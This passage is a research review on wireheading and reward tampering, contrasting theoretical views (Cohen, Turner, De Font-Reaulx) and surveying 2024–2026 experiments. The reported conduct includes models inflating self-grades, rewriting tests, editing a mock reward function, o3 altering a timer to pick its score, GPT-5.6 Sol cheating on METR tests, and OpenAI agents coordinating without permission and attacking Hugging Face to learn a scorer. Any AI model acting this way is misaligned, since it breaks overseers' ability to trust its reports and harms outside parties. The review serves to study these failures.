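A 10% doubt therefore has little effect on an agent whose tampering would do real damage to the world, but it matters a great deal when tampering takes little effort and does almost no damage. A robot with its own navigation camera could tape over the reward camera in a moment and go on cleaning. The floor would be as clean as before, and the robot's owner might notice only that the reward had stopped responding to dirt.

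The agent can do better by testing first. Suppose a test takes one step, costs the whole 0.9 that the step would have earned, and reveals which goal is right. If the number counts, the agent gains 0.1 at every later step by tampering, and if the world counts, it goes back to work. Over N steps, the test is worth its cost if

p × 0.1 × (N − 1) > 0.9.

If the agent's credence in the proximal model is 10%, the test is worth running when the agent cares about more than 91 steps. If the credence is 0.1%, the agent must care about about 9,000 steps. An agent that cares about only five steps should not run the test at a credence of 10% unless doing so loses less than 0.04 in reward. A bias against the proximal model therefore postpones the test without ruling it out, but a short horizon can make the test pointless. Cohen makes the same point with an agent that cares only about its next five rewards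 and has two models, one a billion times more likely than the other.

The sheet of paper can show the agent what determines the reward it receives, but the calculation assumes that a test can also show which goal is right. Knowing what determines the reward is enough for an agent that ranks its plans by the reward it expects to receive. An agent that wants the world to be good, and treats the reward as a report about it, would conclude only that the report can be wrong. It would keep its original 10% doubt, because no reading can show whether readings are what ultimately matters. The fact that the proximal model cannot be refuted therefore supports Cohen's conclusion only if the agent's goal is already the reward it receives, or if the agent gives that goal enough weight to make tampering worthwhile.

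### Whether reward becomes the goal

Cohen's agent tries to maximise reward from the outset. The hosts of Hear This Idea put to him a view they credit to Alex Turner, that trained agents may not try to maximise reward at all. On this view, reward shapes an agent's behaviour during training but need not become what the agent wants.

The reasoning is that when a robot receives a reward for binning a newspaper, the training algorithm strengthens the computations that led it to do so. If the robot acted because it recognised trash, the update strengthens its tendency to recognise trash and pick it up. A thought about reward becomes stronger only if it helped to produce the action. If the robot later finds out that a button raises its reward counter, it may understand exactly what the button does and still leave it alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of picking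 up trash.

Selecting agents for high reward can produce agents that want something else, because training selects equally strongly for seeking anything that always accompanies reward. If the reward always comes from reaching a red object, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as agents that seek reward. Evolution similarly selected people for leaving descendants, but most people want many other things.

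Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward, but only if the agent tries every action in every state, usually many times. A robot that did this in the real world would soon damage itself, for example by driving down the stairs. The theorems do not apply to the button if the agent never tries it.

This argument is most convincing for an agent that starts with no knowledge and learns by having its actions reinforced. It does not apply to AIXI, which maximises reward by definition. It is also weaker for a language model, which has been trained on text about rewards and graders before its reinforcement learning begins. From the start of reinforcement learning, such a model can reason about what a grader will reward, and the training can strengthen this tendency.

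Cohen's reply concerns tasks that the agent has to work out as it goes. Suppose an agent plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to spend the first few rounds of each game finding out what earns points and the rest earning them. Cohen argues that this is deliberate reward maximisation, whatever one calls it, and that an agent with a strategy that works so well in unfamiliar settings should at least consider using it elsewhere.

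Cohen grants that a narrowly trained agent can be different. He thinks "just wants to win" and "believes reward comes from winning" can describe the same chess program. Both descriptions imply that the program has an enormous bias towards one explanation of its reward. He prefers the second because it prompts designers to ask where that bias comes from and whether a given agent has it.

In his next example, an assistant has learned to aim at hearing its user say "perfect, that's great", rather than at a number called reward. It needs to hear the words to find out how it is doing, and they reach it through a microphone, so it can interfere with what the microphone picks up. Any agent that keeps learning about its goal has to rely on some physical evidence, and it can forge that evidence.

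Cohen says that evolution is a slow and clumsy optimiser. It selects human instincts only through their effect on how many children people have, and sperm banks are too recent for those instincts to have adapted to them. A training algorithm with a model of the world could test a policy in thousands of imagined situations, including ones with the equivalent of a sperm bank, and correct it before those situations arise. This counters the claim that evolution proves reward-seeking unlikely, but it does not show that training will produce reward-seeking. That depends on whether anyone trains agents on situations where maximising reward and doing the task require different actions.

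Cohen's argument about human motivation is less successful. He says that his critics treat people as pure reinforcement learners, and that inborn drives, such as sexual attraction before any sexual experience, refute them. But the theory he criticises allows for inborn reward circuits, and some of what he calls instinct could work through them. He and his critics also disagree about whether the brain can be born with goals as well as rewards, but the answer would have little bearing on a robot.

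The video-game argument shows that a capable agent must use rewards as information, but it doesn't settle whether the agent would want to forge them. People who play a new game also watch the score to learn what counts as success, yet few of them then edit the file that stores the high scores. Doing so would raise their score without making them better at the game.

### Training that keeps paying for the wrong thing

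If Turner's account is right, a robot rewarded for cleaning will at first come to want clean floors. That would be of limited help to designers who plan to let the robot keep learning from the rewards it receives in the world, because further training can change what it wants.

Many agents plan with a value function, and training continually adjusts its estimates to match the rewards the agent receives. As long as clean floors and high ratings go together, the robot can value either. But over thousands of evenings, the owner will sometimes mistakenly praise a dirty floor in poor light or complain about a clean one. Each mistake shifts the estimates a little away from clean floors and towards whatever earns the owner's praise.

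People can protect their goals from this kind of change, for example by never smoking if they don't want to become addicted to nicotine. A robot could likewise refuse to go near its reward button. But it can't avoid its owner's mistakes this way, because they are mixed in with the ordinary feedback it learns from.

This doesn't prove that the robot will end up caring only about ratings, because a habit can outlast the discovery of what caused it. Someone who found out that a hidden device had trained them to enjoy looking at clouds would probably go on enjoying it, at least for a while. The robot might similarly want both clean floors and good ratings, and it could want clean floors more. It is uncertain which desire would be stronger in an agent that reflects on its own training.

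A mistake in the reward itself is a more direct problem. Suppose an agent is rewarded for its user's fitness and locks the user in a gym. The reward rises while the user is locked in, so training strengthens the behaviour, even if the agent neither wanted reward nor misunderstood its earlier lessons. In Turner's account of how training shapes goals, this training would shape the wrong goal.

Designers could give a person a reward button and tell them to press it only after checking that the agent's work has really succeeded. They could also let the person undo a reward that later proved undeserved. An agent that could learn from such rare rewards could become very useful. The arrangement would last until the agent could take the button or control the person who pressed it.

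### Reward as evidence of a hidden value

Turner separates what reward does in training from what the agent wants. De Font-Reaulx (2026) makes a similar separation in *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk at a symposium on philosophy and reinforcement learning, and adds an account of what the agent aims at. His main subject is natural minds. He asks what in people corresponds to the reward in reinforcement learning, and finds that theories require it to be both a simple, inborn signal that the brain can learn from and what people are ultimately trying to achieve.

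Theories that identify reward with inborn signals, such as those from food or sex, do well on the first task. But they imply that people pursue science and love only to get more of the signal, and that the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produces it. Theories that identify reward with people's considered goals, such as the welfare of their children, do better on the second task, but they can't easily explain where those goals come from, because learning a new goal seems to require an earlier goal to guide it.

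De Font-Reaulx proposes a view he calls evidentialism, in which reward signals provide evidence of a hidden quantity, basic value, and the mind tries to maximise that quantity rather than the signals. He compares this to vision, where the brain uses light on the retina to estimate how far away a tree is, but the estimate is about the tree, not the retina.

In De Font-Reaulx's model, a hidden parameter θ fixes the basic value u_θ(s, a, s′) of taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. The agent never observes θ. After each step it receives a signal o, whose probability depends on θ, and it updates its beliefs about θ by Bayes' rule. It then acts on its estimate of value, averaged over the possible values of θ. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which the signal always equals basic value and the agent knows this. De Font-Reaulx acknowledges that the model resembles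 cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and the corrupt reward channel of 2017. Value reinforcement learning also treated reward as evidence.

An agent can learn basic value without doing any explicit Bayesian calculation. It can put the signal in place of the reward in the usual learning update, and its estimates will converge to the true values of θ\* (the actual θ) if the signal is unbiased:

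E[o | s, a, s′] = u_θ\*(s, a, s′).

The result also requires a separate estimate for each state. The signal may be noisy, as long as its errors average zero. If an outcome has a basic value of 0.6 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of 100 independent readings will usually be within about 0.05 of 0.6. If the sensor also adds 0.2 to every reading, the average will be equally close to 0.8, and more readings will make the agent more confident in the wrong value.

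De Font-Reaulx concedes that learning fails in such cases. His example is an agent whose basic value is healthy eating but whose signal responds to sugar. The Bayesian version similarly requires the agent to have an accurate model of how signals arise and evidence that doesn't systematically mislead it.

Some condition of this kind is unavoidable. The forum post *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* points out that when a reward depends on something the agent cannot perceive, the problem is in general unlearnable, even if none of the agent's mistakes are irreversible. The agent has to start with some knowledge of how what it can perceive relates to the reward.

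### Whether the evidence-using agent would forge its evidence

De Font-Reaulx concludes that a rational agent of this kind does not wirehead, because doing so would mean producing misleading evidence about what it wants to know. A forged reward is like an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know how it works. Reflection can also correct the signal in other ways. For example, someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, even without tasting it.

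This holds for an agent that knows where its signals come from and takes that into account. An agent using the simple update does neither, so a cleaning robot that uses this update and tapes over its lens learns to use the tape, as it would in ordinary reinforcement learning. Forging a signal biases it, so the convergence result does not apply to a simple learner that forges. Only an agent that uses the more demanding Bayesian reasoning would discount the black picture from the taped lens.

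Armstrong and colleagues mention an algorithm that asks a user for a secret password but is indirectly rewarded when the user enters it correctly, which gives it an incentive to reveal the password. The reward depends on the user's answer, even though the question looks like a way to gather evidence.

Even the Bayesian agent could give some weight to a θ under which basic value equals whatever the signal reads, a problem it shares with value reinforcement learning. This hypothesis is the proximal model in another form. If the agent gives it a credence of 10%, the earlier calculation applies, and tampering has the higher expected value if it loses less than about 0.011 under the other hypotheses. De Font-Reaulx's conclusion therefore also requires the agent to start out giving this hypothesis little or no weight. Evolution may have arranged this for people, but designers would have to arrange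 it for an artificial agent.

The designers would also have to make sure the agent's basic value matches what they want. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in regulating the agent's motivation, and it need not correspond to anything real. He imagines a man, Kurt, who tries to maximise holiness. That aim can fully explain Kurt's behaviour even if nothing in the world is holy. An artificial agent could similarly refuse to forge its evidence and work sincerely towards a basic value its designers never intended. It would not be wireheading, but its true reward could still be low.

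The same code does the same thing whether someone calls its reward a goal or a piece of evidence, so evidentialism makes a practical difference only if some algorithms maximise the signal and others maximise a hidden quantity that the signal measures. Temporal-difference learning, the usual update, maximises the signal. An algorithm of the second kind could assume that each signal equals a hidden value plus random noise, and plan to maximise the hidden value. Existing Bayesian methods could probably be adapted to do this, but no widely used algorithm does. Language models trained with standard methods have no explicit θ, so evidentialism would describe them only if something similar emerged in training.

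If an agent did work this way, its uncertainty could make it more cautious. An agent that expects to learn more about what is valuable has a reason to keep its sensors accurate and to avoid irreversible actions, since later evidence might show that those actions destroyed something valuable. Cohen's agent is also uncertain, but its uncertainty gives it a reason to experiment on the reward channel.

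### What each side would predict

The positions make different predictions about an agent that discovers a cheap and unmonitored way to set its own reward counter.

| Position | Premise it rejects | What the agent would do |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Observations can show an agent that its goal lies in the world and not in the message | With a long horizon, test the counter, then forge the reward and protect the forgery |
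| Turner | An agent trained by reward will come to aim at reward | Understand the counter and go on working, unless training has already reinforced forging |
| The objection about continued training | A good goal formed early will survive later rewards | Work honestly at first, then shift towards whatever the rewards favour |
| De Font-Reaulx | The signal an agent learns from must also be its goal | If it is rational, disregard a forged reading and prefer an accurate counter |

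A single observation would rarely show which motive an agent has. An agent that leaves the counter alone might want clean floors, might treat the counter as evidence, or might be waiting until nobody can stop it. Changing what the agent believes about the source of its reward, while keeping the task the same, would be more informative. If the robot learns that its owner now rewards a tidy-looking photograph, it should start arranging photographs if it aims at reward, but not if it aims at clean floors. Researchers have begun to look for such motives in trained models, for example in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026).

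## Language models that can reach their own scores, 2024 to 2026

Researchers who want to study what a trained language model does with access to its own reward channel can easily give it that access, because developers increasingly ask models to judge their own work. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute and Hans Ethan Ting tested one form of decoupling directly. They had models grade their own answers, and varied whether the grade became the model's reward.

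### When writing the grade beats doing the task

Africa and Ting first work out when controlling the channel earns more than doing the task. The observed reward lies between 0 and 1. A task action can affect it only by changing the state of the world, as a cleaning robot does when it bins trash. Another action, a_w, affects the observed reward directly. They make three assumptions:

- a_w always brings an expected observed reward of 1.
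- No task action brings an expected observed reward above r_task, which is less than 1.
- a_w is available in every state.

An agent that takes a_w at every step earns a discounted total of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). No policy can earn more. An agent that begins with a task action earns at most r_task at that step and the maximum at every later step, for a total of r_task + γ/(1 − γ). It therefore loses at least

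1/(1 − γ) − r_task − γ/(1 − γ) = 1 − r_task.

If honest work earns at most 0.8, the agent loses at least 0.2 by doing one step of it. The discount factor cancels out, so making the agent more short-sighted, as MONA does, would not remove this incentive.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions that tampering is always possible, always succeeds and carries no penalty. It also describes the best policy without showing that training will find it. But a model that sets its own reward comes close to meeting the assumptions. Its action consists of an answer y and a grade g, and its observed reward is g, so it can always write g = 1. A good answer and nonsense receive the same reward if both are graded 1. The result therefore predicts inflated grades but little about the answers.

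### The same grade, with and without a reward

Africa and Ting trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. The true reward was an external measure of accuracy. For summaries this was ROUGE, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with that of a reference summary. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

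The experiment had three arms. In the Control arm, the model gave only an answer, and accuracy set its reward. In the Honest arm, it also graded its answer, but the reward ignored the grade. In the Selfgrade arm, the grade was the reward. The table shows grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy.

| Arm | What sets the reward | Inflation on summaries | Inflation on film reviews |
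|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Accuracy | No grade | No grade |
| Honest | Accuracy | About 0.55 | Near zero or negative |
| Selfgrade | The model's own grade | About 0.92 | About 0.20 |

When Llama learned to summarise in the Selfgrade arm, its observed reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In the Control arm, both were about 0.20.

The Honest and Selfgrade arms used the same prompts, so the difference between them comes from letting the grade set the reward. Separating the grade from the reward removed about two-fifths of the inflation on summaries (0.37 of 0.92) and nearly all of it on film reviews. Part of the improvement on summaries probably came from better answers. If Llama was as accurate in the Honest arm as in the Control arm, its average grade in the Honest arm was about 0.75, and letting the grade set the reward would have raised grades by about 0.20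 and lowered accuracy by about 0.15.

### Why separation worked, and what it left

The Honest arm still trained the model on the grades it wrote. The training algorithm, REINFORCE, makes the whole output more likely when the reward is above a running average b, and less likely when it is below. For a prompt x, the part of the update that concerns the grade is

(R̂ − b) ∇ log π(g | x, y).

In the Honest arm, R̂ depends on the answer but not on the grade. For any given answer, this part of the update therefore averages to zero, through the same cancellation that protects decoupled approval.

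In the Selfgrade arm, R̂ is g, and the cancellation fails. A simplified calculation (not from Africa and Ting) shows the effect. Suppose the model can write only 0 or 1, and writes 1 with probability p. The average push on the log-odds of writing 1 is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.09 when p is 0.9, and it stays positive until the model always writes 1. By then the running average is also close to 1, so the updates shrink towards zero, which would explain why the summaries did not improve.

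The cancellation in the Honest arm holds only on average, so grades could still drift by chance over 500 rounds. Training the model's answers also changes weights that it uses for grading. Africa and Ting do not say how many times they repeated each run, so it is hard to judge how large these effects were.

The paper attributes the remaining inflation of 0.55 on summaries to overconfidence that the models already had. ROUGE may also be partly responsible, because a good one-sentence summary can share few words with the reference. A grade of 0.75 for a summary that scores 0.20 on ROUGE is therefore not necessarily dishonest.

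Africa and Ting suggest that inflation was worst on summaries because honest work brings a less certain reward when the task is ambiguous. But no grade can exceed 1, so inflation can't exceed 1 minus accuracy. A model that classifies 80% of film reviews correctly can inflate its grades by at most 0.20, by giving itself full marks every time. The difference in inflation between the tasks may therefore reflect how much room each task left for it, as well as how strongly each task encouraged it.

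Mistral's arithmetic accuracy stayed at 0.75 in the Selfgrade arm while it inflated its grades. Africa and Ting propose that capable models may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward, but in this arm a correct sum earned no reward by itself. A simpler explanation is that Mistral could already add single digits, and training did little to discourage correct answers.

They also warn that separating the grade from the reward might not be enough for a model that understands its situation. Such a model could inflate its grades to influence whether people trust or deploy it, even if the grades never affect its training. The experiment did not test this.

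### When the model is its own judge

A model can also judge its own work in a separate step, where it reads a finished answer and decides whether to accept it. Because the model cannot write its own grade while answering, it has to produce an answer that it will later accept. This is closer to gaming an imperfect judge than to overwriting a score.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models this way on school mathematics problems, with their step-by-step reasoning suppressed. The judge had no answer key. Over training, the share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. The final gap of 74 percentage points was close to the maximum of 80 possible at that accuracy.

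The wrong answers also misled judges from other model families, and a panel that required three families to agree still accepted 55% of them. This illustrates the weakness in voting among observers, because the judges' errors were not independent.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar experiment. When the model's own evaluations were the only reward, its accuracy improved at first and then collapsed, while the reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the correct answers for 10% of the prompts, or even 1%, prevented the collapse. Stopping training early also prevented it, but left the evaluator just as easy to fool.

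*RecurSE* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the format of the verdicts. It studies a model that learns to judge by a list of criteria while a synchronised copy checks its judgements. The checker's score is

S = aU + bB + ε,

where U is the real quality of the judgement, B is a superficial bias, such as a tendency to answer "yes", and ε is noise. The coefficients a and b show how much each contributes. If the judge and the checker express their verdicts in the same way, training the judge to say "yes" also makes the checker say "yes", and the score rises without any better judgement. The proposed remedy gives the two different output formats. This is decoupling in a narrower sense than in the Honest arm, because the model still produces its own reward.

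### From flattery to reward code

An earlier experiment asked whether a model that learns minor forms of cheating will go on to tamper with its reward. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues trained language models on a sequence of tasks that rewarded cheating, then gave them access to a file that appeared to contain their own reward function. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, rebuilt the sequence with small changes:

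1. The model answers a philosophical question and earns reward for agreeing with the user's stated views. The original task used political questions.
2. The model rates bad poems by a user who hopes to enter a graduate programme, and earns reward for a generous rating.
3. The model checks whether someone has completed a list of safety steps, and earns reward for reporting that they have, although they haven't. A note warns that the user will check.
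4. The model does the same task with a different version of the list.
5. The model has to report how many training episodes have taken place, but no file contains the answer. It can find the apparent reward function and change it.

Denison's models had no training on the fifth task. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models rewrote their reward function in less than 1% of attempts. Neither retraining the models to stop the simpler forms of cheating nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behaviour.

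McKee-Reid and colleagues took OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini through a series of tasks, training it on its successful attempts at each one before moving to the next. They compared two versions of this process with the same budget for generated text. In the first, the model had one try at each problem. It never tampered with the reward function, and two of the three runs ended early because it produced too few successes to train on. In the second, the model could see its reward, reflect on it and try again, up to five times. Two of the three runs produced a few cases of reward tampering.

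Reflection also led models to cheat without any training. gpt-4o-mini never falsified the list in 10,000 single attempts at the fourth task, but it did in 2% of series in which it could reflect and retry. More capable models falsified it more often, up to 97% of the time. Reflection without training never led the models to alter the reward function.

The apparent reward function was a mock-up, and changing it did not affect any model's training. So the experiments show that a model may try to alter a file it takes for its reward function, but not that it has learned to do so because tampering raised its reward. The tasks were also artificial because McKee-Reid and colleagues rewarded only cheating in the first four. Like Denison and colleagues, they note that some models that failed to report honestly were confused. A few tried to complete the missing items themselves, although their instructions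 said it was too late.

Uuk and colleagues rate Denison's experiment as "weakly plausible" evidence of reward hacking. The label describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability. They accept that models can go from flattery to tampering, but are less sure that this would happen without a training sequence that leads to it.

### Tests that the model can rewrite

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave models write access to a reward channel that did affect their training. Two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, wrote programs to solve coding problems. A program earned 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The models could also rewrite the tests, although no prompt suggested it.

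After training, Wu and Tang gave each model write access and counted how often it tampered. They then removed the access and measured how many problems each model could solve.

| Model | Write access during training? | Tampers when it can | Solves the problem when it cannot tamper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Yes | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | No | 2.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | 78.9% | 1.9% |
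| Llama-3.2-3B | No | 1.9% | 6.8% |

Access during training therefore made the models tamper far more often and perform worse at the task. The same can happen with simpler agents. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), all 20 training runs in a small gridworld solved the task when no tampering action was available, but only 4 of 20 did when one was.

Wu and Tang saw the tampering develop in the same three phases in all five repetitions with each model. In roughly the first ten training steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but usually with checks that their own programs failed. They then tried honest solutions for about 15 steps. When these rarely worked, they returned to rewriting the tests, this time successfully, and kept doing it.

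Whether and when the models resumed tampering depended on how little reward honest work earned. When the problems were easier, Phi-4-mini never resumed tampering, although Llama did. Limiting how many correct solutions could contribute to each update made both models resume sooner. This fits Africa and Ting's condition, in which the incentive to tamper is 1 − r_task. A model whose code always compiles and solves 15.2% of problems earns about 0.96 per attempt, against 3.5 for successful tampering. If rewards are scaled so that 3.5 becomes 1, r_task is about 0.27 and the incentive is about 0.73.

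Wu and Tang then looked for evidence of why the models tampered. They compared the models' internal activity on pairs of sentences that differed only in whether someone took an illegitimate shortcut, and used the average difference as a measure of "shortcut" thinking. A tampering attempt scored higher on this measure than an honest one about 97% of the time. Similar measures for deception and awareness of being evaluated tracked tampering less closely. Wu and Tang conclude that the models were mainly taking an opportunistic shortcut. This is compatible with Turner's view that training can strengthen a behaviour without making reward the model's goal, but a correlation in two small models cannot settle the question.

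Reducing the reward for attempts that scored high on the shortcut measure cut tampering to 24.9% in Phi-4-mini and 15.1% in Llama. Having another language model identify and penalise cheating cut it to 31.6% and 23.6% respectively. Both penalties reduced tampering much less than training without access did. Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting a model's permissions is generally simpler.

### Cheating in evaluations

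Models also cheat in tests that are not used to train them. The forum post *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* cites an evaluation of OpenAI's o3 by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR found that o3 tried to reward hack in between 1% and 2% of its task attempts. In one attempt, o3 had to make a program run faster and altered the time measurement, which let it choose its own score.

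METR (2026) reported in June that a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). The result depended on how METR treated the cheating.

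| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond what its tasks can reliably measure. Based on other evidence, METR did not believe the model was significantly better at software and research than the best existing models.

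METR counts both exploiting bugs in the test and using methods that the task forbids as cheating. The figures therefore do not separate cases where the model interfered with its score from cases where it found the answer by a forbidden method. METR also says that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

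An evaluation does not update the model's weights, so cheating there cannot be a response to reward from that evaluation. The model may have learned to cheat in earlier training, or it may be pursuing a good result for another reason. Keeping the evaluation score out of training would not remove either cause.

### Agents that wanted to understand the scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated without permission and about 700 joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's automatic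 scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

The agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had tasks that a set-up mistake had made impossible. Honest work could earn them nothing, so in Africa and Ting's terms r_task was zero. Many already knew they could not solve their tasks and wanted a general way to make the scorer pass them. They also wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers. They were therefore responding to their beliefs about the scorer, not to rewards it had given them.

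An agent can want to fool a scorer without wanting a high score for itself. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the others, which an agent interested only in its own score would have no reason to do. But the agents who organised these experiments looked for volunteers with little of their working budget left, so some volunteers had little to lose. Agents that joined the attack recognised that it was unethical and outside their task, but they reasoned that the research would be broadly useful and tended to want to help the others.

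The investigators inferred these motives mainly from the agents' written reasoning, which may not show everything that influenced an action. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say that, except where noted, it removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Restraint is as hard to interpret as tampering. The models that Wu and Tang trained without access rarely tampered when they later got it, but they had never been able to learn that tampering could raise their reward. An agent may also behave well by mistake. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes language models that scored well on a hidden measure of safety in one gridworld because they misunderstood how the gridworld worked. METR warns that a drop in visible cheating among future models could mean that they have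 learned to avoid detection.

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether models behaved differently depending on what they had been taught about their grader, the program that scores their work. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other's, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership preferred finishing the task. The researchers then gave both copies a task that could be completed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

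They used documents because a capable model may recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test. They also gave the grader and the leadership opposing preferences, because in early trials a model that learned only what one party wanted often assumed that the others wanted the same. Following the grader could then have been an attempt to please its developers.

The researchers applied the method to versions of o3 saved during a training run without safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, which suggests that more training made the model more responsive to what it thought the grader rewarded.

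Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Across coding tasks, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version that had learned to exploit tests shifted by 86 points.

This is better evidence about motive than a count of altered scores, but it does not show that the grader's approval is the model's final goal. A model that sought approval to avoid further changes to its weights, for example, would behave the same way in this test. Cohen's argument also concerns much more capable agents that would experiment on the channel itself. In the promise task, the late version of o3 could win approval by finishing the work, so its 87% rate does not show whether it would rewrite the score if it could.
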